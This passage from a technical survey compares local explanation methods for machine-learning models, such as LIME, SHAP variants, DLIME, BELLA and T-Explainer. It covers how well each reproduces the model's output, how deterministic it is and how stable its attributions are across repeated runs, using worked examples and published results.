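This happens because LIME draws its samples without regard to the kernel width and weights them afterwards. In an image, even the nearest altered copy lacks a whole patch. As the width shrinks, the weights of all the altered copies approach zero, so only the original affects the fit. The penalty on large coefficients then outweighs any improvement in fit, and the best surrogate is a constant equal to f(x), which has no residual at x but gives every feature a coefficient of zero.

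Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, s-LIME, draws samples at a distance that matches the width. For images it fades patches towards black by a random fraction instead of removing them, and for tables it adds small random noise to the values. As the width shrinks, the contributions approach the gradient instead of zero. In the running example, if s-LIME fades each feature towards zero by less than half, all the samples stay in one linear region. The fit then has no residual, and its contributions of (2, 3) and constant of −2 match the formula from the network's weights.

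s-LIME had higher neighbourhood fidelity than LIME on most smooth models. For a small neural network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, its R² was 0.79, compared with 0.31 for LIME. For VGG16, an image classifier, on handwritten digits, the two were about equal (0.56 and 0.57). But Gaudel and colleagues chose the best width for each method separately and scored each method on its own samples, so a method could score higher because its neighbourhood was smaller and therefore easier to fit. Their comparison of the features each method found is better evidence. With a logistic regression on COMPAS, where they knew which features the model used, s-LIME recovered all of them and LIME recovered 52%.

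As a tradeoff, s-LIME no longer measures the effect of removing a feature. With a small width, it measures only the effect of small changes. Small changes usually have no effect in a decision tree or random forest, so the contributions go to zero again. s-LIME also does not work for text, since a word cannot be partly present.

### Forcing the surrogate through the point

Koriche and colleagues, in their paper of September 2026, make output reproduction a condition of the fit. They represent each input as a list of features with values of +1 or −1, with the constant as an extra feature that is always +1. Their explanation is a list of weights w that minimises the average squared error on samples around x, subject to two constraints:

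- w · x = f(x), so the surrogate's prediction at the explained point is exactly the model's output
- at most k of the weights are nonzero, counting the constant

The paper calls the first constraint anchoring. In its example of a loan with an 8% interest rate, a two-feature explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, which add up to the 8% rate. Kernel SHAP satisfies anchoring but generally not the second constraint, because it gives almost every feature some contribution. Keeping only its largest contributions would change the total and violate anchoring.

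The encoding of absent features also affects the numbers here. The forced fit in the running example has contributions of (2, 2) and a constant of −1 when absent features count as 0. If they count as −1 instead, the same fitted function has contributions of (1, 1) and a constant of 1. In both cases, the contributions and constant add up to 3.

Finding the best explanation means choosing which k weights to use, and the number of choices grows very quickly. Koriche and colleagues give two algorithms. One uses an exact optimiser. The other starts from the empty explanation, where the constant accounts for the whole output, and improves it in small steps. After each step, it moves to the nearest list of weights that satisfies both constraints.

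Koriche and colleagues tested these methods against LIME on neural networks for 16 datasets, with ten predictions from each, five nonzero weights and 5,000 samples. The networks' outputs ranged from −1 to 1. LIME's average error at the explained point ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a dataset about matching records of places. In 7 of the 80 classification tasks, the error was more than 1. The classes are at −1 and +1, so this is more than half the distance between them, not more than the full distance, as Koriche and colleagues say. A surrogate that falls short by more than 1 is still closer to the class the network didn't predict.

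LIME often had better neighbourhood fidelity than the exact optimiser. On Nomao, its error was 0.190, compared with 0.224 for the optimiser. We should expect this, because forcing the surrogate through the explained point cannot improve the best achievable fit. In the running example, this constraint raised the sum of squared errors from 2.25 to 3. Across the 160 tasks, LIME's relative advantage correlated with the size of its miss at the explained point (r = 0.92).

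Koriche and colleagues argue that the sacrifice is worthwhile because anchored explanations are more relevant. They measure relevance by how much the model's outputs differ from f(x) on the inputs where the surrogate makes the same prediction as it does at x. For example, an explanation of a loan decision that mentions only income and debt is relevant if applicants who match on both usually get the same decision.

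Anchoring makes it possible to bound this error. An anchored surrogate predicts f(x) on these inputs, so its error there is the difference between the model's output and f(x). The relevance error is then the neighbourhood error averaged over part of the neighbourhood, and it can exceed the overall average only by a factor that depends on how small that part is. In the main experiment the factor was 4.79. Without anchoring, the surrogate's error on these inputs is no longer the difference between the model's output and f(x), so the bound does not apply.

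LIME's relevance error was higher than the exact optimiser's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. LIME's error was 1.3 times the optimiser's at the median and about 6 times on a credit approval dataset. Koriche and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing constraint, noting that on four datasets their methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

The experiment does not quite support that explanation. Relevance depends only on which inputs the surrogate treats as equivalent to x. Adding the residual to LIME's constant would make its prediction at x exact, but it would shift every other prediction by the same amount. The same inputs would still be equivalent to x, so the relevance error would not change. The anchored methods must have done better because they selected different features or weights. The constraint may have led to those choices, but matching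 f(x) is not enough to produce them.

The method gives up some neighbourhood fidelity and also loses numerical detail. It converts each numerical feature into ranges before fitting, so, like tabular LIME, it cannot distinguish two values in the same range. Exact optimisation is also slow. Within two minutes, the optimiser proved its answer was the best for every prediction on datasets with up to 69 binary features, but for only 2 of the 60 predictions on those with 149 or more. The step-by-step algorithm took under 0.15 seconds on a graphics processor and found explanations of nearly the same quality, but could not prove they were the best.

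### Letting the surrogate bend

If the model is curved near the explained point, another option is to use a nonlinear surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model that is highly nonlinear even close to the prediction may have no faithful linear explanation. They suggested using the error of the fit to choose among several kinds of surrogate, but left this for later work.

*Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* (ICML 2026) proposes PL-LIME, which replaces each feature's straight line with a piecewise linear function anchored at the explained point. This lets an increase in a feature have a different effect from a decrease. In the earlier example, where a model predicts high health risks for both underweight and overweight patients, a patient in between could get one slope for gaining weight and another for losing it. The method then shrinks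 the estimated effects, some of them to zero, to keep the explanation short. The paper reports higher local fidelity and stability than LIME on synthetic and real data.

Anchoring here means something different from Koriche and colleagues' constraint. If each feature's function is zero at the explained point, the surrogate's prediction there is its constant term, which equals f(x) only if the method fixes it at that value. PL-LIME also gives each feature a pair of slopes instead of one number. The slopes show what would happen if the feature changed, but they do not divide the output among the features. Because each feature has its own function, the surrogate also cannot represent an interaction like the one in the running example, where neither feature changes the baseline output without the other.

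Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, propose HF-LIME, which builds the surrogate from hinge functions. A hinge function is zero on one side of a threshold and rises in a straight line on the other, and hinges can be multiplied together to represent interactions. HF-LIME draws its samples from a ball around the explained point instead of drawing them widely and weighting them afterwards. LEMON, an earlier method, samples the same way but fits a linear surrogate, so comparing the two shows what the hinges add.

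Shrestha and colleagues tested the three methods on five datasets with three types of classifier and six kernel widths. They measured the root mean square error on 50,000 new samples around each explained point. Compared with LIME, the error was on average 47% lower with LEMON and 65% lower with HF-LIME. Better sampling therefore accounts for much of the improvement, and the hinges removed about a third of the error that remained.

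The averages hide some variation. HF-LIME is not the best in every case, although Shrestha and colleagues write that it is. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, the errors were 0.985 for LIME, 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.228 for LEMON. LIME's error is remarkably high, since the outputs are probabilities and a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5.

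These figures don't measure the residual. HF-LIME still fits its coefficients to the whole sample, so, like LIME, it can miss the explained point, although a more flexible surrogate will often miss by less.

HF-LIME's method of turning the surrogate into an attribution creates a further problem. It adds up the coefficients of the hinges that involve each feature without multiplying them by the hinges' values at the explained point, so the contributions may not add up even to the surrogate's own prediction. For example, a surrogate with one hinge can perfectly match the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat beyond x = 1, using a constant of 1 and a coefficient of −1. At x = 2 the hinge is zero and the prediction is 1, but HF-LIME gives x a contribution of −1, which brings the total with the constant to 0. The attribution therefore has a residual of 1, and the contribution has the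 wrong sign, since x can only have raised the output.

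## What determinism means and where randomness enters

A deterministic method makes no random draws, so it returns the same attribution every time for the same model, input and settings. LIME and most of its variants fit their surrogates to random samples, so a second explanation of the same prediction can differ from the first. Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, include determinism among the properties they want from an explanation and define it as avoiding randomization steps. They object that such steps can produce different explanations for the same data, which leaves users uncertain.

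Researchers often discuss determinism as "stability", a term with several meanings. For example, *T-Explainer* (Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues, 2024) calls a method stable if its explanations are consistent both across repeated runs and across similar inputs. A method can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on the other.

### Similar inputs, retrained models and other methods

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, distinguish consistency, which means that identical inputs get identical explanations, from continuity, which means that similar inputs get similar ones. Gradient × input is consistent but not continuous. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), it gives (1.01, 3) at the point (1.01, 1) and (1.98, 2) at the point (0.99, 1) on every run. The attributions differ because the second unit switches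 off between the two points, even though the output barely changes, from 2.01 to 1.98.

A method can also score well on continuity yet rank features differently from run to run. Schiller and colleagues attributed a model's uncertainty, rather than its prediction, to the 11 features of a wine dataset. A sampling version of SHAP had the best continuity score of the five methods they tried, but the rank correlation between its repeated runs was only 0.005. It gave the features nearly equal scores, so small differences between runs reordered them. The model's uncertainty came from random dropout, which also adds variation, but gradient-based methods with the same dropout reached rank correlations of about 0.97.

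Determinism also doesn't require an explanation to stay the same when the model is retrained. Two training runs can produce models that are equally accurate but use the features differently, and a good method should then give different attributions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separate the two kinds of variation by using one seed for training the model and another for the explanation method. Only variation that remains when the trained model is fixed counts against the method's determinism. Training has several random steps, including the initial weights, the order of the data and random regularisation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends recording the random state of each step, since one generic seed may not be enough to reconstruct a training run.

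Two deterministic methods can disagree on every run. For the running example, exact Shapley values are always (1.5, 1.5), and Integrated Gradients always gives (2/3, 7/3). *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) lists LIME's sensitivity to its own sampling and the disagreement between methods as separate findings. It also cites work in which grouping ages into ranges, a change of settings rather than a random draw, changed SHAP's feature importances.

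### What a fixed seed does

A program's random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed normally produces the same random numbers, so fixing the seed usually makes a random method repeatable.

Suppose a user estimates the Shapley values in the running example from one randomly chosen order of the features. The attribution is (0, 3) if x₁ comes first and (3, 0) if x₂ does. With a fixed seed, every run gives the same one of these results, but both miss the exact values by 1.5 per feature. A user who never changes the seed will not find out that another seed reverses the explanation. A lender could also try several seeds and keep the most convenient result.

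*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) accepts a fixed seed or a deterministic sampling algorithm as a way to keep LIME consistent. Its stricter ideal is that any differences between the explanations should be imperceptible, whichever sample LIME draws. Rerunning LIME with different seeds tests this. Recording the seed is still worthwhile because it lets an auditor recompute the explanation an applicant received.

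A seed may also fail to control every random draw. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed for Kernel SHAP's choice of masks had no effect when the method sampled masks rather than using all of them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that changing the order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers even when the seed is the same.

### Where attribution methods draw at random

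LIME draws its perturbed inputs at random. *Explainability Fact Sheets* points out that explanations of tabular data have an extra source of randomness, because a value must be drawn within each range, whereas for text and images a mask fully determines the perturbed input.

Kernel SHAP samples feature subsets, or masks, when there are too many to use them all. Hwang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 masks, enough for every subset of 10 features. Three of their four datasets had 8 or 10 features, so only the fourth, with 16 features and 65,536 subsets, required sampling. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) set the limit at 512 masks, enough for every subset of the words in a text of up to nine words.

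**Background data.** SHAP's background set is often a random selection of training examples. Hwang and colleagues used 100 examples, a size they describe as common in SHAP's tutorials. When the set is small, the attributions can depend heavily on which examples are drawn. Suppose the training data for the running example consists of (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the user draws one of them as the background.

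| Background | Constant term | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | (0, −3) | 3 |
| both | 3 | (0.75, −0.75) | 3 |

The sign of x₂'s contribution depends on which background is drawn, even though each row gives the exact Shapley values for its background and reproduces the output.

**Feature orders.** Methods that estimate Shapley values from feature orders sample those orders at random, because d features have d! orders, or over 3.6 million for ten features.

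### When the model's own output changes

The model can also return different outputs for the same input because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If each small number is added to 1 separately, the total rounds back to 1 both times.

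A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, and the split can depend on how many inputs it processes together. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) notes that the same input can therefore give slightly different results when processed alone than in a batch. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that on a shared server, other people's requests can change the result.

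Yuan and colleagues ran language models with 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size, always selecting the most probable next word so that sampling added no randomness. For one model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation across the 12 combinations of about 9 percentage points in 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

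In another of their examples, which bears directly on attribution, two runs produced the same text up to the point where the probability of "know" as the next word was 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in the other. A user who wants to explain this probability might remove one word of the prompt at a time and measure the change. If the probability can shift by three percentage points between runs, a one-point change after removing a word is weak evidence that the word mattered. Users may not notice the problem from the text alone, because earlier work by the *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) group found that probabilities can shift even when the generated words stay the same.

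These effects usually disappear if nothing about the computation changes. Delaunay ran models on a local machine and got bit-identical outputs when he repeated a request. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) says that repeated runs on one device typically agree, but nothing guarantees that two types of processor will. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore uses "determinism" for agreement on the same machine in the same environment, and "reproducibility" for the stronger requirement of agreement across hardware.

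For small networks in 32-bit arithmetic, the differences are usually negligible. Ortigossa and colleagues found that attributions from gradient × input changed by about 0.00001 between runs. The method uses no random draws, so rounding probably caused the change. For a large model, users can compute in 32-bit arithmetic, keep the batch size fixed and record the hardware.

### Exact totals from random draws

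Determinism and output reproduction are independent. The running example, with its output of 3 at (2, 1), has a case for every combination.

| | Reproduces the output | Misses the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | Exact Shapley values: always (1.5, 1.5) | Removal of single features: always (3, 3), which adds up to 6 |
| **Random** | One sampled order: (0, 3) or (3, 0) | LIME with sampled masks: contributions and prediction both vary |

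When the order is sampled, each contribution is equally likely to be 0 or 3, so it has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A check of the residual would not detect this variation, because the contributions always add up to 3.

Averaging over n independent orders divides the standard deviation by √n. With 100 orders, the standard deviation is 0.15, so the estimated contribution of x₁ will usually be between 1.2 and 1.8. The estimates for x₁ and x₂ always add up to the same total. Their ranking remains unreliable, because the exact values are equal but the estimates tie only if exactly 50 of the orders put x₁ first, which happens about 8% of the time. The other 92% of the time, one feature appears more important than the other.

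Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) show in *Shapley Values* how to reduce this variation by pairing each sampled order with its reverse. If features interact only in pairs, the average over one order and its reverse is exact. In the running example, the average of (0, 3) and (3, 0) is always (1.5, 1.5), so the random choice of order no longer affects the answer.

When more than two features interact, the total can still be right while the contributions are wrong. Mayer and Wüthrich give an example in which features 1 and 2 interact only with each other and features 3, 4 and 5 interact in a more complicated way.

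| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 | −0.726 |
| One order and its reverse | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 | −0.726 |

The estimates for the first two features are exact. Feature 4 gets about two and a half times its correct contribution and overtakes feature 5, but errors in the other two features cancel the excess.

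Kernel SHAP gets an exact total from its constraints. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the calculation. The method first computes v(none) and v(all), the outputs with no features and with all of them. It then samples n of the remaining masks and chooses the contributions φ that minimise

(1/n) Σ [ v(none) + z·φ − v(z) ]²

subject to φ₁ + … + φ_d = v(all) − v(none)

where z·φ adds up the contributions of the features that mask z keeps. The sample affects only the first line.

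In the running example, the remaining masks keep either x₁ or x₂, and both give an output of 0. If a share p of the sampled masks keeps x₁, the method minimises pφ₁² + (1 − p)φ₂² while holding φ₁ + φ₂ at 3, which gives φ₁ = 3(1 − p) and φ₂ = 3p. If 60 of 100 sampled masks keep x₁, the attributions are (1.2, 1.8), and if 45 do, they are (1.65, 1.35). The standard deviation of each attribution is again 1.5/√n. The actual software would use both masks here and get (1.5, 1.5), but with many features it has to sample.

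Covert and Lee ran Kernel SHAP 250 times on one prediction about income and found that nearly all of its error came from variance rather than bias. They could not prove that the method was unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich later argued that strictly it isn't, because a sample can contain too few different masks to determine the contributions. They also proved that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as Covert and Lee had conjectured. To make the error shrink faster, Covert and Lee pair each mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the first mask removes.

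### Fixed choices and their costs

A deterministic method has to replace the random draw with a fixed choice, which can introduce an error that repeated runs do not reveal because it is the same every time. Users can detect the variance of a random method by running it again, and Covert and Lee use that variance to estimate how far a sampled Shapley value may be from the exact one.

Several methods illustrate this tradeoff. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees. Radulovic and colleagues propose BELLA, and Ortigossa and colleagues propose T-Explainer. *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021) presents DLIME, a version of LIME without random perturbations.

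| Method | Fixed choice | Reproduces the output? | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | Every subset of features | Yes | None, for the chosen background |
| Tree SHAP | Weights from the tree's branches | Yes | Depends on the order of the splits |
| DLIME | A cluster of training examples | Not in general | The cluster may be too broad or too sparse |
| BELLA | The nearest training examples | Not in general | The neighbourhood may cover the whole dataset |
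| T-Explainer | A step size for each derivative | Not in general | The steps may be too large |

**Full enumeration** is the safest option when there are few features. Ortigossa and colleagues cite a practical limit of about 15 features from SHAP's documentation. Fifteen features have 32,768 subsets, so one explanation with 100 background examples takes about 3.3 million model evaluations.

The background also has to be fixed. Using all the training data avoids a random draw but takes a lot of computation, so some users summarise the data with a few cluster centres found by the K-means algorithm. Hwang and colleagues found that this reduces the variation between runs, but that the attributions can be far from those for the full training data. In the running example, using the centre of (0, 0) and (2, 2), which is (1, 1), as the background gives contributions of (1, 0), whereas using both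 examples gives (0.75, −0.75). The constant term also changes, so the contributions and the constant term add up to 3 in both cases.

Tree SHAP avoids sampling by working through the branches of each tree. Without a background set, it handles an absent feature by following both branches of any split on that feature and weighting each branch by the number of training examples that took it. Ortigossa and colleagues write that sampling makes even SHAP's model-specific variants unstable, but in their own tests Tree SHAP's attributions did not vary between runs.

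Mayer and Wüthrich point out that Tree SHAP usually gives different values from the sampling methods, because it defines the output for absent features differently. Suppose a tree outputs 10 if an input has both of two features and 0 otherwise, and that it splits on x₁ first. Of 100 training examples, 45 have both features, 45 have neither, 5 have only x₁ and 5 have only x₂. The constant term is 4.5. For an input with both features, Tree SHAP's contributions are 4.75 for x₁ and 0.75 for x₂. Filling in absent features from the training examples gives 2.75 for each.

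Tree SHAP gives x₁ more because 90% of the examples that pass the first split also have x₂, so x₂ seems to add little. A tree that split on x₂ first would compute the same outputs, but the contributions would be (0.75, 4.75). Both attributions are repeatable and add up to 10 with the constant, but how they divide the credit between x₁ and x₂ depends on the order of the splits.

DLIME groups the training data into clusters, finds the training example nearest to the point being explained, and fits a linear model to the predictions for that example's cluster. Fixing LIME's seed would have been simpler, but the DLIME paper argues that randomly generated data can look very different from the training data.

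The clusters can be large. For a breast cancer dataset, the method divided all the training examples into two clusters. As the paper describes the procedure, every point in a cluster gets the same fitted model, so two sets of coefficients would have to explain every prediction. A single linear fit can miss much of the variation within a cluster. Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and a cluster contains the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best-fitting line is 4x − 2, which predicts 14 at x = 4, where the model outputs 16. Its slope is 4 everywhere, while the true slope rises from 0 to 8 across the cluster. Small clusters can also produce poor fits. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that a method that uses only training data may approximate the model badly where there are few examples.

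BELLA chooses a separate neighbourhood for each point it explains. It sorts the training examples by distance from that point, fits linear models to larger and larger groups of the nearest ones, and keeps the group with the best score. A closer fit and a larger group both improve the score. BELLA selects features by cross-validation, and it splits the data into consecutive slices without shuffling, so this step is deterministic too.

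BELLA's formula usually gives a value close to the model's output but not equal to it. In an example from Radulovic and colleagues, the model predicts that a telephone customer is worth $551, and the formula gives about $557. They prefer large neighbourhoods because they want explanations that apply to many cases. But on a dataset about wind, the neighbourhood always contained all the training data, so BELLA was fitting one linear model to the whole dataset. This also explains its nearly perfect score there for giving similar explanations to similar inputs.

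DLIME and BELLA still depend on chance through the sampling of their training data. A different sample from the same population could produce different clusters or neighbours, and rerunning either method on the same data will not reveal this variation.

**T-Explainer** estimates the gradient by moving each feature a small distance h up and down:

[ f(xᵢ + h) − f(xᵢ − h) ] / 2h

with the other features unchanged. It chooses h by a deterministic search. In the running example, small steps give the correct gradient of (1, 3). Steps of 2 cross into other linear regions and give (1.25, 2.75), which is equally repeatable.

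T-Explainer's contributions are slopes, so they need not add up to the output. Its formula comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near x by f(x) plus the gradient times the change in the input. But Ortigossa and colleagues replace the constant f(x) with the model's average output. If the average in the running example is 3, adding the slopes gives 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, while the model's output is 3.

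The T-Explainer paper describes its method as approximately satisfying local accuracy. In its tests on a neural network, however, T-Explainer's total was within 0.1 of the predicted probability for only 56% of predictions with 4 features and 49% with 20. The rates for SHAP were even lower (43% and 28%), although SHAP's contributions should match the output by construction. Radulovic and colleagues measured zero error for SHAP on all 12 of their datasets. A mismatch in the constant term or the output scale could explain the low rates.

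Categorical features bring randomness back into T-Explainer. Slopes make little sense for a feature that is either 0 or 1, so the method adds random noise to such features in the training data, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the noisy data, and explains that copy. Two users who each fine-tune their own copy may therefore get different attributions, and neither set strictly explains the original model.

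## What repeated runs show

Researchers measure how much a random method varies by explaining the same prediction several times with the same model and comparing the attributions. They can compare the size of each contribution, the order of the features, or only the top few features.

### LEAF, an early framework

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced LEAF (Local Explanation evAluation Framework), which scored both agreement at the explained point and agreement between runs. LEAF first shortens each explanation to its K most important features, then computes two scores:

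- Local concordance is 1 minus the absolute gap between the model's output and the shortened explanation's prediction, with a minimum of 0.
- Reiteration similarity compares the features that two runs select. It divides the number that both runs selected by the number that at least one selected, and averages this ratio (the Jaccard similarity) over all pairs of runs.

If two runs each select four features and have three in common, their similarity is 3/5.

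In one example, a random forest used ten features, mostly personality traits, to predict whether a person often consumed caffeine, and gave a probability of 0.72. Amparore and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each, limiting each explanation to four features (K = 4). LIME's selection varied between runs, and its average concordance was 0.78. SHAP selected the same four features every time. Dropping the other six lowered its total from 0.72 to 0.67, so its concordance was about 0.95.

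Amparore and colleagues explained 100 inputs from each of four datasets, with six types of classifier and 50 runs per input. SHAP selected the same features in every run only on the dataset with ten features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and by default Kernel SHAP evaluates up to 2,048 subsets plus two for each feature, so it could use them all. The other datasets had 15, 30 and 279 features, so SHAP had to sample subsets, and the features it selected varied between runs. They concluded that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general. Small neural networks and support vector machines had some of the least repeatable explanations. Repeatability differed little between correct and incorrect predictions.

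Reiteration similarity does not measure the size or order of the contributions, so two runs that select the same four features in opposite orders get a perfect score. The score is also hard to compare across datasets. Two random selections of four features have an average similarity of 0.27 if there are ten features to choose from, but less than 0.01 if there are 279.

### Fifty runs of LIME, SHAP and Re3

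Barua and colleagues compared Re3, their exact method for ReLU networks, with LIME and SHAP on three-layer networks. They used 50 random seeds on 15 test inputs from each of five datasets and reported three measures.

The first is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the features in two runs:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σδᵢ² / [d(d² − 1)]

where δᵢ is the number of places that feature i moves and d is the number of features. It is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The second measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a feature's importance across runs divided by its mean. The third counts how often the top feature changes.

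| Dataset | Features | Rank correlation: LIME | Rank correlation: SHAP | Coefficient of variation: LIME | Coefficient of variation: SHAP | Top-feature changes: LIME | Top-feature changes: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 0.677 | 0.941 | 0.071 | 0.081 | 302 | 60 |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 0.669 | 0.807 | 0.176 | 0.258 | 233 | 108 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 0.671 | 0.915 | 0.113 | 0.086 | 276 | 84 |
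| Diabetes survey | 16 | 0.732 | 0.720 | 0.131 | 0.294 | 390 | 160 |
| Spam e-mail | 57 | 0.094 | 0.508 | 0.185 | 0.350 | 648 | 419 |

On every dataset, Re3 had a rank correlation of 1.000, a coefficient of variation of 0.000 and no changes in the top feature. The article's text gives 276 as LIME's lowest number of changes, but its table gives 233 for the motion sensors.

Re3 gets these scores because it makes no random draws. The gradient would get the same scores, and so would a method that always listed the features alphabetically. The result confirms that the software is deterministic, but it is no evidence that Re3's explanations are better in other respects.

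SHAP had the higher rank correlation on four of the five datasets, but also the higher coefficient of variation on four of the five. These results are compatible. Suppose one method gives two features average scores of 10 and 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The coefficients of variation are 0.1 and 0.5, which average 0.3, but the order of the features almost never changes. Another method gives average scores of 10 and 9.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its coefficients are only about 0.05, but if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the order reverses in 39% of runs. The coefficient of variation also becomes very large for features whose average contribution is close to zero, even if those features are unimportant.

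Rank correlation has a different weakness in that it treats the top and bottom of the list alike. Swapping the top two of 57 features leaves the correlation at 0.9999, while swapping the bottom two of four lowers it to 0.8. LIME's very low correlation on spam could therefore come largely from dozens of unimportant features changing places, but the count of top-feature changes suggests a more serious problem. Fifty runs on 15 inputs give 735 pairs of consecutive runs, so if the count compares each run with the one before, LIME's top feature changed 88% of the time.

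Barua and colleagues conclude that sampling methods become less reliable as the number of features increases. The spam results fit this, but LIME's best rank correlation was on the diabetes survey, which has 16 features. The study used only five datasets and a different network for each, so the effect of the number of features is hard to separate from the effects of other differences.

### Why SHAP varied on Iris

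The variation in SHAP's explanations on Iris is surprising, because four features have only 16 subsets and Kernel SHAP's default number of samples is more than enough to cover them all. Retraining cannot explain the variation, because Re3 derives its explanations from the network's weights, and they would also have changed if the network had.

The differences between runs probably come from the background set. On the datasets where Hwang and colleagues used every subset and kept the trained model fixed, the top three features still changed. When they used all 313 training examples of a diabetes dataset as the background, the changes disappeared.

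This is still an inference, because the main text of the Re3 article does not specify the SHAP version or the background. Variation could also come from a version that samples feature orders, or from a limit on evaluated subsets that is too low to cover all 16. Rerunning Kernel SHAP with all 120 Iris training examples as the background could settle the question. Each explanation would need at most 1,920 model evaluations (16 subsets times 120 examples).

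The variation on Iris was also fairly small. An average correlation of 0.941 is what we would see if two features next to each other in the ranking swapped places in about 30% of comparisons and nothing else changed. In the Iris explanation that Barua and colleagues show, SHAP gives the two sepal measurements contributions close to zero, so a slight change in the background could easily swap them.

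### Separate seeds for the model and the explanation

Hwang and colleagues' *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* tested five types of model on four datasets. They used five seeds to train the model and five to draw a background of 100 examples, varying one seed while keeping the other fixed. Five runs give ten pairs to compare for each input.

Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 examples, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large ones, with about 45,000 examples each. This is possibly because more training data makes the models more alike but does not reduce the variation from a background of 100 examples.

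The amount of disagreement between runs depended heavily on how it was measured. For FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, the set of top three features differed in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Almost none of the same comparisons passed the threshold for substantial disagreement when measured by Euclidean distance, which combines the changes in all the contributions. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability.

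Part of the contrast, however, comes from the thresholds. Any change in the set of top three features counts as disagreement. The distance threshold comes from a model that divides a total of 0.4 among the features at random. With ten features, the threshold is about 0.125, so a rerun could move more than a fifth of the total from one feature to another without counting as disagreement. The result shows that small changes in the contributions often change the top three, but a stricter distance threshold would have made the two measures look less different.

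A change in the top three can also be trivial if the third and fourth features are nearly tied. Hwang and colleagues therefore checked the top feature separately. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about loan delinquency, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. For 67.7% of the inputs, the five runs did not all give the same top feature. Both figures describe the same runs, so authors need to specify which one they report. On the two small datasets, the top feature differed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of comparisons.

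The model gave one applicant in the German Credit dataset a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Across five runs, the contribution of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from 11th to 2nd. No feature was among the top three in at least four of the five runs, so a lender that had to give the applicant its principal reasons could not rely on any single run. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same test, three features were among the top three in at least four runs.

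Hwang and colleagues recommend that users report the results of several runs. For each feature, users would give the range of its contributions, the range of its ranks and how often it reached the top three. This seems sensible because it lets users see whether a particular explanation is unstable.

### When the scores of two features overlap

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, use repeated runs to estimate a distribution of scores for each feature. If the distributions of two features hardly overlap, the user can trust their order. For two distributions p and q, the separation is

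D(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. If both are normal with standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, this becomes

D = [2Φ(z) − 1] / Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Conti and colleagues call an explanation k-stable if the top k features are all separated from their neighbours in the ranking by at least a chosen threshold. They use 0.9, which for normal distributions requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. With independent errors, a single run would then put two such features in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

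Researchers ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four datasets, with the same background data and number of samples for both methods. On two datasets, SHAP's scores were nearly identical across runs. On the other two, the features' SHAP score distributions overlapped, especially for the less important features. For a random forest trained on one of these two, a heart disease dataset, SHAP had the higher k-stability for 64% of inputs and LIME for 26%, with ties on the rest. On the other, a mobile phone price dataset, the figures were 84% for SHAP and 4% for LIME.

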